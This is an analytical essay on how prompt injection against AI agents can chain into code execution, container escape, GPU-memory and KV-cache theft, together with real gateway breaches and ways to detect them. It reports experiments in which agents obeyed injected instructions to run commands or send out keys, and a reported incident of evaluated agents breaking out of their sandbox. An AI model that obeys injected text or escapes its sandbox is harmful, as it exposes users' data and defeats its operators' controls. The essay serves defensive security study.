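Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with the story of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held the billing records. A user who couldn't overwrite those records directly told the compiler to save debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote them.

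The usual remedy is to make the program use the permissions of whoever asked for each action. Hardy's compiler would then have tried to write the debugging file with the user's permissions and failed. The remedy is much harder to apply to an agent, because a tool call doesn't record which part of the prompt caused it.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in software teams. One developer's service is allowed to report its own errors, but not to change files on another developer's computer. If an error message includes repair instructions and the other developer's coding agent carries them out, the service has in effect used the agent's authority.

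### From text to running code

An injected instruction can do harm by making an agent open the wrong file, but every route to the lower layers requires the agent to run code that the attacker chose. Two sets of experiments tested whether agents will do this.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked CAI, an agent that security testers use to look for flaws in other people's servers. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and Rynning had discovered and reported the weakness they exploited. They set up a web server with a malicious page and told CAI to examine it. They wrote on the page that it contained a vulnerability and included an instruction for the agent to run a command. In most versions, this command would have given the server's owner control of the agent's machine.

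The researchers tried 14 variants of the attack, most of which disguised the command in different ways, and ran each one ten times. The agent complied in 128 of the 140 attempts, after about 20 seconds on average. The paper's headline success rate is 100% because it counts a variant as successful if it worked at least once. In the paper's most detailed example, the researchers stopped the last command just before it ran. In another, the agent sent its environment variables, including an access key, to their server.

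CAI is an unusually easy target because its instructions told it to exploit flaws automatically when it could, so a command that looked like an exploit fitted its job. Such a command would not fit the job of an assistant that reads contracts. After the researchers added several layers of protection, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. However, one of the new filters looks for a phrase that appears in the researchers' own attacks, so this result is weak evidence that the protection would work against an attacker who used different wording.

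Fu and colleagues tested ordinary coding agents on a larger scale. Each agent had to repair a failing test in a small to-do-list application. The attacker controlled a service that the application depended on, which returned an error message with false repair instructions. The instructions were to do something the task didn't need, such as send a secret key to another server, install an unknown package or change a file's permissions. The researchers tried ten attacks on five models in four programming languages and ran each combination 15 times. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials (94.8%).

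The trials ran in an isolated environment with fake keys, and the agent's commands didn't need human approval. Most trials also used a simple research agent. Commercial products resisted better, but the attacks still succeeded 61.3% of the time on OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Code. For three attacks that these products had mostly or entirely blocked, replacing explicit commands with vaguer language about repairs raised the success rates from 0–13.3% to 33.3–73.3%.

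In the experiment most useful to the law firm, researchers put the same malicious text in three places. They repeated the test 45 times for each combination of model and place.

| Where the agent found the text | Success with GPT-5.4-mini | Success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A document written before the task began | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in reply to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

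The supplier's contract was written before the task began, so the relevant figures are 8.9% and 2.2%, or four successes and one success in 45 trials. Attempts to steal an access key through the document never worked. The supplier might do somewhat better, because he could write something that suits a contract, whereas instructions for fixing a software error may look out of place in one. Even so, 94.8% would greatly overstate his chances.

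A document also can't respond to what the agent does. In a further test, a hostile service chose each instruction based on what the agent had already done. It had the agent collect details of its own network identity, then information about other machines, and finally credentials. All three models in this test completed every stage in all 15 trials. An attacker trying to reach the GPU would benefit from this kind of exchange, because he has to find out which software and hardware he is dealing with. The supplier could have such an exchange only if the instructions in his contract first got the agent to contact a server he controls.

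Warning the agent in its instructions that error messages might be misleading or unsafe didn't help much. The attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy against sensitive actions cut those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of similar legitimate tasks.

### When the agent sends the data itself

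The supplier can steal a client's file without running any code only if the model follows his injected instruction, the agent can open the file, and there is a way to send the contents outside the firm.

The law firm's agent can fetch files for any lawyer who is allowed to see them. A file's contents might leave through a web address in the agent's answer, as in NVIDIA's example. If the agent's container can connect to the internet, the tool that runs short programs would provide another route. If the firm closes both routes, the agent may still open the wrong file, but the supplier won't receive it.

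An injected instruction can reach anything the lawyer could open through the assistant. It can't reach the model's weights or the drug company's data, because the agent has no tool for either. But the thief gets the client's file as readable text, which is more useful than a copy of the KV cache.

The experiments with coding agents show that an attacker can make an agent send out secrets. In 294 of 300 trials, the research agent sent a fake private key to a server standing in for the attacker's, though always in response to a live error message.

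### When the code runs next to the model

If the supplier's text causes the agent to run a program he wrote, that program runs in the agent's container and has access to the uploaded files and perhaps the internal token. He can get the model's weights or other lawyers' prompts without attacking anything else only if the container also has access to the model.

At the law firm, an injected instruction doesn't reach data on the GPU, because the agent and the inference server run in separate containers, and the agent's container has neither the model's files nor a GPU. A route would open if the firm put both programs in one container to save effort, or let the agent's container read the directory with the model's files. Someone who runs an agent and a model on the same personal computer may have this kind of setup without thinking about it.

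The weight files would be the easiest thing to steal, because the program only has to read and send them. An 8-billion-parameter model that stores each parameter in two bytes takes up 16 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in just over two minutes. If the file permissions let the program read the weights, the theft needs no exploit.

Page tables make it hard to read the model's GPU memory, even from inside the same container, so the supplier would do better to target the server. If his program runs under the same user account as the server, it may be able to read the prompts the server leaves in host memory. It might also be able to change the server's files so that his code runs inside the server the next time it starts.

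### When the code escapes to the host

If the agent's container has no access to the model, the supplier can try to escape the container. He needs an unpatched flaw that works from inside a running container, such as Copy Fail. NVIDIAScape does not work from there.

Root access on the host would expose every other container, including the drug company's, along with any prompts or KV cache blocks in the host's memory.

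The host can't read GPU memory like a file, so reaching data there takes one more step. But root can control the GPU's driver, which fills in the page tables. While preparing GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to find out where it put the page tables. They also treat control of the driver as equivalent to being able to read all of the GPU's memory. A supplier with root could therefore probably read the drug company's data too, although replacing the driver would interrupt every program using the GPU and might attract attention. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this kind of access.

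Researchers have demonstrated container escapes, but they started with code they had put in the container themselves. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning recommend running CAI in a container to limit the damage from an injection. They acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker could escape the container through a flaw in the container software or the operating-system kernel, but they didn't test this.

### When a GPU program attacks the GPU's memory

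A container's restrictions don't stop rows of memory cells on a GPU from disturbing each other. If the agent's container has a GPU, the supplier's code could therefore try GPUBreach without first escaping the container. The supplier would need the agent to start a GPU program on a vulnerable GPU that the agent shares with somebody else.

A successful attack would give the attacker the GPU memory of every tenant on the card. Lin and colleagues tested how much an attacker could learn from an unlabelled copy of that memory. They read the memory of a GPU running a language model, which took about a minute and a half. They then compared simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, with those of known models. Within about 15 minutes, they could tell which of four model families the weights came from, even if the model had been fine-tuned. Knowing the model's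 design would make it easier for an attacker to interpret the rest of the data.

Time would be a serious problem for the supplier, because Lin and colleagues spent hours searching for usable bit flips with ECC off and days with ECC on. The weak bits also differ from one card to the next, so he couldn't do the search in advance on a card of his own. The law firm's tool runs short programs that add up invoices, so any sensible time limit would end the attack. An agent that starts overnight training jobs for a research team would be a far better target for him.

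A tenant such as the drug company doesn't need injection, which would make more sense against a GPU that a company keeps for its own staff.

### Stealing from the KV cache by changing one number

*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) identifies the inference server's table of KV cache blocks as a smaller target than the page tables. Each entry is just a block number, so changing it makes the server read a different block.

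Say the attacker's request uses block 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the second bit from the right flips, the entry becomes 0111, or block 7. If block 7 holds part of another user's prompt, the model will use that text as it writes the attacker's answer. In general, flipping bit $k$ (counting from zero at the right) changes the block number by $2^k$.

In one test, the attacker asked how to treat flu while another user asked about stage 2 lung cancer. After the researchers changed one entry, the attacker received an answer that expressed sympathy about the lung cancer and recommended surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. Changing one entry leaked the other user's information with all seven models they tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker doesn't have to interpret the keys and values, because the model turns them into words.

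The researchers made most of these changes in software, by overwriting the entry themselves, but they also report proof-of-concept attacks on vLLM with real Rowhammer flips. With either method, the changed entry has to point to the block that holds the other user's question. When they pointed it at a block with standard formatting text instead, the answer shrank to a single token and leaked nothing.

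A newly started server hands out blocks in order, so an attacker who knows its settings can often predict which block the victim will get. Once the server has used every block at least once, the attacker has to guess, and might get some other user's data or nothing useful. The flip also has to happen after the server has filled the attacker's block but before it has finished the answer.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can send requests to the server and run a program on the same machine. Code in the law firm's agent container might meet both conditions, because it runs on the same host as the inference server and may be able to use the internal token to send requests to the firm's model. The code might not need a GPU. vLLM now keeps the block table in GPU memory for most models, but an older mode keeps it in the host's memory, where an ordinary program could attack it with Rowhammer.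 Nobody seems to have tried this attack from an injected agent, and it would work only if the host's memory were vulnerable. It would expose only other users of the law firm's model, because the drug company's data never enters that server's cache.

The same flaw can change another user's answer. If the flip occurs in the victim's entry, the model answers the victim's question using the attacker's text. In 248 medical cases, 5.2% to 41.1% of the answers seemed to fit the question but recommended less urgent care than they should have. The percentage depended on which model answered and which model judged the result. vLLM's developers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026 and proposed a fix that checks whether each block belongs to the request.

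### Comparing the routes

| Route | What must be true once the model follows the text | Data reached | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the data itself | The agent can open the data, and there is a way to send it out | Files that the user may open | Low |
| Code runs next to the model | The agent runs code, and its container can read the model's files or the inference server's memory | Model weights and possibly other users' prompts | Low with this set-up, but closed at the law firm |
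| Code escapes to the host | The agent runs code, and the host has an unpatched flaw that works from inside a container | Keys, other containers' files, host memory and probably GPU memory | Medium, and mostly a question of patching |
| A GPU program attacks GPU memory | The agent runs code, its container has a GPU, the card is vulnerable and shared, and the program can run for hours or days | All tenants' GPU memory and possibly the whole host | High |

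The difficulty ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured the four routes on one system. At the law firm, only the first route and the container escape are currently open to the supplier. The first is the greater worry for the firm, because it gets him the documents he probably wants and doesn't depend on a flaw in the container or the GPU. The drug company should worry more about the escape, because the law firm's agent can't open the drug company's data.

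### The 2024 survey's example chain

In their 2024 survey, Banerjee and colleagues already sketched an attack that starts with a prompt injection and reaches a GPU's memory. The injected text triggers a bug in a software library, which makes the system access the same rows of memory repeatedly. These accesses flip bits in the model's weights, and the damaged model gives a wrong answer.

This attack is an illustration that the researchers didn't carry out. According to the figure's caption, such flaws can combine to leak data, but this example isn't quite data theft because damaging the weights doesn't reveal any data. To steal data, an attacker would have to damage a page table or the inference server's block table instead.

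The weakest step in the sketch is the one from the library bug to the bit flip. Most library bugs won't produce a working Rowhammer pattern by accident, so the bug would have to let the attacker run their own program. The sketch would then be much the same as the GPU attack described above.

Even so, later work gives the sketch some support. When the survey appeared, nobody had publicly shown Rowhammer working on an NVIDIA graphics card. GPUHammer did so the following year and damaged a model's weights in much the way the sketch describes.

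The survey discusses several other combinations, again without testing them. In one, an attacker uses flaws in the software around the model to gain higher privileges, then gets the victim's workload moved onto the same machine as his own. This would make a GPU attack more practical, since an attacker who rents a GPU normally can't choose whose workloads share the machine.

### Has anyone run the whole chain?

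No published experiment seems to go all the way from a prompt to another tenant's GPU memory, although one could have been missed in such a fast-growing literature. Published work covers the start and end of this path separately.

The experiments on injected agents stop once the agent has run a command or sent out some data, and none of them puts another tenant's memory at risk. GPUBreach and GPUThor assume an attacker who can already run GPU programs. BlockJack assumes one who has a program on the right machine and can use the model. *Cascade*, the later paper by Banerjee and colleagues, also assumes an attacker with a workload on the same machine.

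The missing pieces are an agent that follows an injected instruction to start a hostile GPU program, and a container that stays up long enough for the program to finish. The agent may be the easier part, because it would only have to start one program and leave it running. In one of the attacks on coding agents, Fu and colleagues told the agents to keep retrying a pointless repair, and successful runs lasted 100 rounds and used between 2.7 and 45 million tokens.

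## Have attacks across layers been carried out?

Attackers have crossed between layers in real systems. In the incidents that security companies have described in detail, they used stolen keys and ordinary software flaws and did not attack GPU memory. Researchers have tried more ambitious combinations in the laboratory, where they can assume some steps that a real attacker would have to carry out.

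### How Cascade combines weaknesses

In *Cascade* (March 2026), Banerjee and colleagues collected known weaknesses at every level of an AI system. The collection includes 100 research papers on attacks against models, 100 published flaws in AI frameworks and libraries, and a set of hardware attacks such as timing leaks and bit flips. They labelled each one by what it lets an attacker do, such as steal secrets, tamper with data, get harmful output, stop a service or gain access.

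A testing tool uses the collection to help people find weak points in their own systems. The tester describes the system, the attacker's goal and the type of attacker (remote, privileged or hardware). A language model picks weaknesses that fit, arranges them into a sequence and tries them. When an attempt fails, the model swaps in another weakness and tries again until something works or time runs out. It may also add a step that upgrades the attacker from one type to the next.

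One sequence that the tool found uses a prompt to plant false entries in an assistant's database. Researchers already knew that such entries can make an assistant repeat falsehoods to other users, but planting them normally requires permission to write to the database, or a public source that the assistant copies from. A flaw (CVE-2024-8309) in LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to databases and tools, removed this requirement by letting a crafted prompt change the command the library sent to a database. Someone with only chat access could therefore plant the entries.

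In another combination, Banerjee's team added a malicious Python package to the kind of model that people publish and download. When someone used the model, the package sent their prompts to the attacker's server. This attack resembles real incidents much more closely than the paper's main case study does.

### The case study

The case study's target is a chatbot with two protections. One component rewrites each prompt before it reaches the main model, and the rewriting tends to disrupt carefully worded attacks. A separate model filters out harmful requests.

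The attacker first crashes the rewriting component through a software flaw, and the chatbot continues without it because its designers made that component optional. A memory fault then gets a harmful request past the filter. Finally, the wording of the request has to overcome the main model's training to refuse. The case study ends with a harmful answer and doesn't show data theft, but it combines a software flaw, a hardware flaw and a weakness in a model.

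The researchers put the chance of the memory fault at 97.3%. In their tests, the filter then let 82% of the harmful requests through, and the main model answered 82%. Multiplying these gives

$$0.973 \times 0.82 \times 0.82 = 0.654,$$

or about 65%. Other versions of the second step gave results between 57% and 77%. The paper's text puts the last rate at 80%, not 82%, but it also reports 41 successful prompts. That would be 82% if there were 50 prompts, as in the filter test, so the higher figure is probably right.

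### What the 65% leaves out

The 65% is a calculation, not a count of successful attacks. The 97.3% comes from another team's paper about Rowhammer on DDR5, the memory in ordinary computers. The case study needs a flip in one particular place during the short time the request is in memory, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that such precise control is difficult in practice. The GPUBreach team, which had no such time limit, needed about three hours to find each useful flip on a GPU.

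Multiplying the rates is only correct if each one describes what happens after the earlier steps have succeeded. For a chain with three steps,

$$P(\text{chain}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2),$$

where the last term, for example, is the chance that step 3 works given that steps 1 and 2 did. The researchers measured the filter and the main model separately, so they don't know how often the same request beats both.

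This matters fairly little. Suppose both tests used the same 50 requests, with 41 beating the filter and 41 beating the model. Only 9 requests would fail at each stage, so between 32 and 41 would beat both. The chance of the whole chain succeeding would therefore be between $0.973 \times 0.64 = 62\%$ and $0.973 \times 0.82 = 80\%$.

The steps missing from the calculation matter much more. It leaves out the first step, crashing the rewriting component. The flaws the paper suggests for this date mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the attacker would probably need a new one on a well-maintained system. The calculation also assumes that the attacker already has a program on the same physical machine as the filter. If that happens one time in ten, the result falls from 65% to about 6.5%. If the crash also works only half the time, it falls to about 3.3%.

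Both of those extra numbers are made up, and an attacker may be able to improve them by trying again. If he starts ten programs in the cloud, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of landing on the right machine, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. That alone would raise the 6.5% back to about 43%. A probability for an attack chain means little without stating how many attempts the attacker gets and which steps he can repeat.

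It is also unclear whether an attacker would want this chain. In the same paper, the filter blocked only 63% of the harmful requests that a small model failed to refuse. The other 37% got past both protections without any hardware attack. An attacker willing to reword or slightly change his request could presumably keep trying until one got through.

### Break-ins at exposed gateways

Real attackers seem to prefer the gateway. Microsoft (2026) describes three break-ins at AI services that it investigated, the first at a LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM could serve as the law firm's gateway, which holds the vendors' keys.

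A flaw in LiteLLM's feature for testing connections to tools (CVE-2026-42271) let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway. A second flaw (CVE-2026-48710), in a web library that LiteLLM uses, could let an outsider skip the login. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers came in through the exposed gateway, and what it saw is consistent with their using both flaws.

The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables, which included the model vendors' keys, the gateway's master key and its database password. They used the password to log in to the database, which ran on a separate cloud service, and copied its records of models and of the keys the gateway issues to its users. They also downloaded a program disguised as a system service, prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency, removed other criminals' miners and added a login key so they could come back.

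| Software | Probable way in | What the attackers took | What they installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway | Two flaws in the exposed gateway | Vendors' keys, master key, database records | Miner, disguised program, login key |
| RAGFlow, which answers questions from documents | The exposed application; the exact flaw is unknown | Model vendors' keys, as administrators entered them | Code that runs whenever RAGFlow starts, and a login key |
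| Kestra, which runs automated workflows | A flaw that bypasses the login | Other containers' environment variables | Miner |

The LiteLLM attack crossed layers, though not in the way the laboratory papers describe. It began in the model and tool layer, took secrets from the container's settings and continued in a database on another machine. Microsoft reports no container escape, and the mining didn't require one, because any program in a container can use the host's processor. The miner was of a type that runs on the CPU, which makes sense because a gateway only forwards requests and has little use for a GPU.

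The Kestra case comes closer to a container escape. The operator had given Kestra's container access to the socket through which Docker accepts requests, and the attackers used it to read the settings of other containers on the machine. Wiz's researchers had to exploit a flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit to reach a similar socket, which they then used to take over the host. The Kestra attackers could probably have taken over the host too, but Microsoft describes only data collection and mining.

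Other reports describe similar attacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the security company Darktrace found one in June 2026 on a LiteLLM gateway running on a rented Amazon machine. The machine had permission to use Amazon's hosted models, so the attackers could have run up a large bill on them or looked for confidential prompts, but Darktrace saw only cryptocurrency mining. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers also searched a running gateway for its master key and tried to identify the models behind the gateway. The key was in the program's ordinary memory, on the host.

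Sharma and Sedai (2026), in *Breached in 86 seconds*, reconstructed a theft from an inference server's container on Microsoft's Kubernetes service. Credentials had left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in the container. The attacker didn't need a known software flaw or a container escape.

### TeamPCP

The largest of these campaigns began when a criminal group that calls itself TeamPCP, and that Google tracks as UNC6780, tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy when they built their releases. According to Techzine's *TeamPCP compromises Python libraries via supply chain attack*, the group used the altered scanner to steal the token LiteLLM's developers use to publish new versions, then published the two tampered versions itself.

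Their malicious code had three parts, according to Trend Micro. The first searched for more than 50 kinds of secrets. The second was a set of tools that could spread through a Kubernetes cluster and take over all of it. The third was a backdoor that let the group run more code later. So the group had planned for its attack to cross layers. If someone at the law firm had installed a routine update to the gateway, TeamPCP could have gained control of every machine that the orchestrator manages, including those with GPUs.

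The two versions appeared on 24 March 2026 and were gone from the Python package index within an hour. SOCRadar, which sells threat intelligence, estimates that the attack still exposed more than 2,500 organisations. LiteLLM's official container image wasn't affected, but a firm that built its own image during that hour and fetched the latest version would have included the malicious code.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. In the incidents Google examined, attackers also tried to move from the compromised AI software into the rest of the victim's network. They valued the gateway mostly for the network access and keys it gave them.

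Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that TeamPCP's newer malware steals tokens from the memory of the processes that build software on GitHub. The group can use these tokens to publish altered packages that pass automated trust checks. It also sells credentials for AI tools to other criminals.

The group also uses prompt injection. Help Net Security mentions attacks on AI coding assistants and on security scanners that rely on a language model. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes malware containing extreme requests about weapons, probably so that such a scanner would refuse to examine the file and miss the malicious code in it. This real attack combines injected text with running code, but the text is meant to get the code past a scanner, whereas the injected instructions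 in the laboratory experiments made an agent run the code.

Brandefense, a security vendor, reports another malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026. It also reports that CISA has added a GPUStack flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. GPUStack manages groups of machines with GPUs, so an attacker who controlled it could probably start GPU programs. One vendor's report is weak evidence, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that anyone read another tenant's GPU memory.

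### What Mandiant's testers managed to do

Companies also pay testers to attack their systems, which can reveal paths that criminals haven't used yet. In the Mandiant test where an assistant copied sensitive code to the testers' own repository, the assistant managed the company's code and the automated process that builds and releases its software. Such an assistant might also be able to change the contents of the company's container images, but the testers only copied code and didn't attack the container or compute layer.

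Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes earlier tests that went further into the victims' systems:

- Several chatbots passed users' text into database commands, including one that looked up order numbers, and the testers used this to retrieve customers' order records.
- Another chatbot could summarise its own log. The testers put malicious text in the log and asked for a summary. This opened the text in a browser on the server, which gave them access to other parts of the company's cloud account.
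- A flaw in one agent's tool let the testers recover the key that the agent used to read sensitive support tickets.

The first closely resembles the LangChain attack in *Cascade*, so that part of the paper looks realistic. All three began with text typed into an AI application and ended with data or access that the application should have protected. In each case, an ordinary programming mistake made the second step possible.

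Mandiant also found that its clients worried about the wrong threats. The managers of one company wanted protection against theft of their model and tampering with its training data, but their application used an outside vendor's model, so they had neither to protect. Mandiant instead found that developers had stored chatbot conversations in users' browser histories, where anyone with access to the computer could read them.

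Testing has also caused at least one real incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which provides machine learning tools, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*.

### What attackers take

Criminals and researchers have so far gone after rather different things.

| Target | Reported incidents | Laboratory attacks |
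|---|---|---|
| Keys and passwords | The most common target, usually in settings, files or ordinary memory | GPUBreach recovered encryption keys from GPU memory |
| Computing time | Mining on victims' machines, and GPUs rented on victims' accounts | Not a goal of GPUBreach, BlockJack or *Cascade* |
| Models, source code and stored prompts | Several extortion cases in 2026 | GPUBreach read model weights from GPU memory |
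| Other users' data in GPU memory | No known case | GPUBreach and BlockJack |

Attackers favour keys because they are small, easy to find and easy to sell. A stolen key also keeps working after the victim fixes the flaw that exposed it, until someone replaces the key. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google found a server used to organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

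Attackers who want GPUs can get them without exploiting a flaw in one. In April 2026, an attacker used stolen access to a victim's cloud account to start powerful GPU machines at the victim's expense, ITPro reports. SiliconANGLE traces the access to an exposed GitHub token. If the cloud company shared those GPUs between customers, the attacker would have been in the same position as the drug company and could have tried Rowhammer on other customers, though there is no sign that this happened.

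In the second quarter of 2026, extortionists stole models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies and threatened to publish them. One healthcare company lost a proprietary model along with its drug research. The thieves probably copied files, which is much easier than reading weights out of GPU memory.

### What incident reports miss

There is no known case of theft from GPU memory, but it may have happened unnoticed, and incident reports mostly cover attacks that somebody noticed. A cryptocurrency miner slows the machine down and keeps contacting outside servers. A stolen key leads to strange logins or an unexpected bill, and an extortionist tells the victim what he has taken. Someone who reads another tenant's GPU memory might leave no such signs.

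A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there have been $N$ such thefts, and each had a chance $d$ that someone would detect it and publish a report. If the cases are independent and $d$ is small, the chance of seeing no reports at all is about

$$e^{-Nd}.$$

This falls below 5% only when $N$ is greater than about $3/d$. If one theft in ten came to light, the absence of reports would suggest fewer than about 30 thefts. If only one in a hundred did, there could have been almost 300. Nobody knows what $d$ is for GPU memory.

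Even when investigators know about an attack, they can't always tell how it happened. Microsoft couldn't determine which flaw let the attackers run code in RAGFlow, because the suspect parts of the application all run inside one process, and Microsoft's monitoring couldn't show which of them the attackers had used. Records of how an attack began can also be deleted before an investigation starts. Google Cloud notes that some attackers stayed in their victims' networks for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90.

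The evidence is also limited in which victims it covers. The figures in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, but only for organisations that suspected an attack and hired Mandiant. Security companies also have a reason to publicise threats that their products address, so attacks on gateways may look more common than they are. Academic researchers have less reason to write about simple attacks, because a paper on copying a password out of a settings file would be hard to publish, even though criminals do this routinely.

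Even if investigators might miss GPU memory theft, there is reason to expect it to be rare. Anyone who breaks into a gateway can get prompts, answers and keys within minutes, while an attack on GPU memory takes hours or days of preparation. A criminal who wants money has little reason to attack GPU memory while so many gateways are open to the internet. The argument is weaker for an attacker, such as a rival company on the same GPU or a government's spies, who wants one particular victim's data and can't find an easier way in. Such an attacker would also have no reason to install a miner or demand a ransom, so investigators would be less likely to hear about the theft.

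## What does each layer show a defender, and what does it hide?

Detecting a theft from GPU memory depends on what the operator records. A record helps only if it contains a detection signal, an event or measurement that differs between normal operation and an attack. A cryptocurrency miner produces a strong signal because it keeps a processor busy for days. The supplier's hidden instruction produces a much weaker one because the assistant normally reads contracts and runs short programs all day.

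The records also belong to different companies. The law firm runs the agent and the gateway, so it can log every prompt and tool call. The cloud company owns the machine, so it controls the records of the host and the GPU. Neither company can follow a long attack chain from start to finish without the other's help.

### Records of prompts and tool calls

An agent's developers usually write code to log each prompt, each tool call with its arguments, and each result. The gateway can keep its own log, because everything passes through it in plain text. It can also record who sent each request, which model answered and what the request cost.

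*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects the same text from outside the agent. It attaches a probe to the software library that encrypts the agent's connections, and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption. A bug or malicious change in the agent's own logging code therefore doesn't affect the record, although an agent that used a different encryption library could presumably avoid the probe.

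*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a monitoring scheme that covers 14 kinds of threat, from prompt injection to model theft. For each one, it lists the ways an attack could arrive and the records that might reveal it. The table gives some examples from the paper, with innocent explanations added for illustration.

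| Threat | What to record | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through a document | Source and hash of each retrieved passage | A passage changes unexpectedly | Someone corrected the document |
| Injection through a tool's output | Format and length of each output | Sentences in a field meant for a yes or no | The tool's developer changed the format |
| Overload | Number of tool calls per prompt | A sudden jump | A lawyer asked about 200 invoices |
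| Theft of documents through search | User, question and documents retrieved | Very broad questions that retrieve many documents | A lawyer is starting on a new case |
| Mix-ups between users | Owner of each cached item and of the request that uses it | The owners differ | None, if the labels are right |
| Tampering with the model's files | Changes to the store of model files, and each file's hash | A change outside the normal release process | An engineer made an urgent fix by hand |
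| Tampering with a running inference server | Attempts by other programs to attach to its memory | Any unexpected attempt | A developer is looking for a bug |

These records wouldn't do much to stop the supplier. Searching retrieved text for commands, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would also flag ordinary contract terms, such as an order to pay within 30 days. Their other suggestion, looking for documents that change unexpectedly, would miss the supplier's contract because it contained the hidden text from the start. The source of each passage is probably the most useful record. It wouldn't raise an alarm, because the lawyer uploaded the contract herself, but after a theft an investigator could see that an odd tool call came straight after text from outside the firm.

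Their paper is a position paper, so they don't measure how many attacks the scheme would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. They also leave out threats unrelated to the language model, such as ordinary software flaws. The scheme therefore covers the model and tool layer in detail but includes little about how code escapes a container.

Logs also give attackers a new target. A complete log of the law firm's prompts contains a second copy of its clients' documents, so someone who can read the log can get them without attacking a GPU. Zhang and colleagues recommend masking sensitive details before storing a log and recording who reads it. But an investigator may need the masked details. A hash of a contract would prove which version the model received, but investigators would still need the contract itself to find the sentence that caused the problem.

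### Why a tool log can look normal

Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to tidy up code but follows a malicious instruction from a web page and adds a backdoor instead. The tool log contains a successful call to run a script, and the host's records contain a shell (a program that runs typed commands) writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but both could look the same if the agent had only tidied the code.

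At the law firm, the log entry for the invoice program might contain the program's text and the total it returned. It doesn't show what the program did while running, because the agent only starts the program and waits for the result. A careful reviewer might spot malicious code in a short program, but that program could download a second one, whose text would never pass through the agent.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways an attack can do things the agent's log doesn't show. A script can do its work and disappear within milliseconds, between a monitor's periodic checks. Or, before exiting, a program can start another one that runs independently, so the log would show a finished tool call while the attack was still running.

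King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much each kind of record reveals. They ran an agent in 4,047 sessions, each in a fresh container, and planted attacks in some of them. They kept each session's prompts, tool descriptions and tool calls, along with its system calls, averaging about 3,500 events per session. Then they gave each kind of record to ten automated detectors.

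The scores below are averages over the ten detectors. A score is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Attack | Prompts and tool calls only | System calls only |
|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies a credential into a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 |
| A tool's description has a false format | 0.672 | 0.844 |
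| Injected text makes the agent run a command | 0.812 | 0.846 |
| Injected text in a retrieved document changes what the agent writes | 0.906 | 0.703 |
| An attacker manipulates the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 |

The credential theft is almost invisible in the prompts and tool calls because the tool's own code reads and copies the credentials, and neither step appears in the conversation. It stands out in the system calls because a program can open a file only through the operating-system kernel. The injected document is visible in the prompts but almost invisible in the system calls, because it affects only the agent's words, and writing a misleading sentence takes the same system calls as writing a true one.

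The supplier's attempt to get his own code running most resembles the third row. The difference between 0.812 and 0.846 is within the margin of error, so neither record is clearly better for detecting the attempt. With either one, the average detector would rank a malicious session below a harmless one roughly one time in six. Detectors could do worse in practice, because those in this test were trained on examples of the same kinds of attack.

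### Watching system calls with eBPF

Administrators usually record system calls on a busy Linux machine with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating-system kernel. An administrator attaches an eBPF program to an event, such as a process opening a file. Each time the event happens, the kernel runs the program, which writes details such as the process and the file name to a buffer. An ordinary monitoring program reads the buffer and determines the response.

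A mistake inside the operating-system kernel can crash the whole machine, so the kernel loads an eBPF program only after verifying that it will finish running, access only permitted memory, and use the kernel's own functions correctly. Loading one also requires high privileges, so the law firm would have to ask the cloud company to do it.

Older auditing systems passed large numbers of events from the kernel to an outside program, which slowed busy machines. An eBPF program can discard irrelevant events straight away. AgentSight, for example, tracks only the processes the agent started. It slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, though Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times. Agent-Warden slowed the tasks in its own tests by 0.2% to 3.5%. Slowdown is therefore not much of a reason to go without these records.

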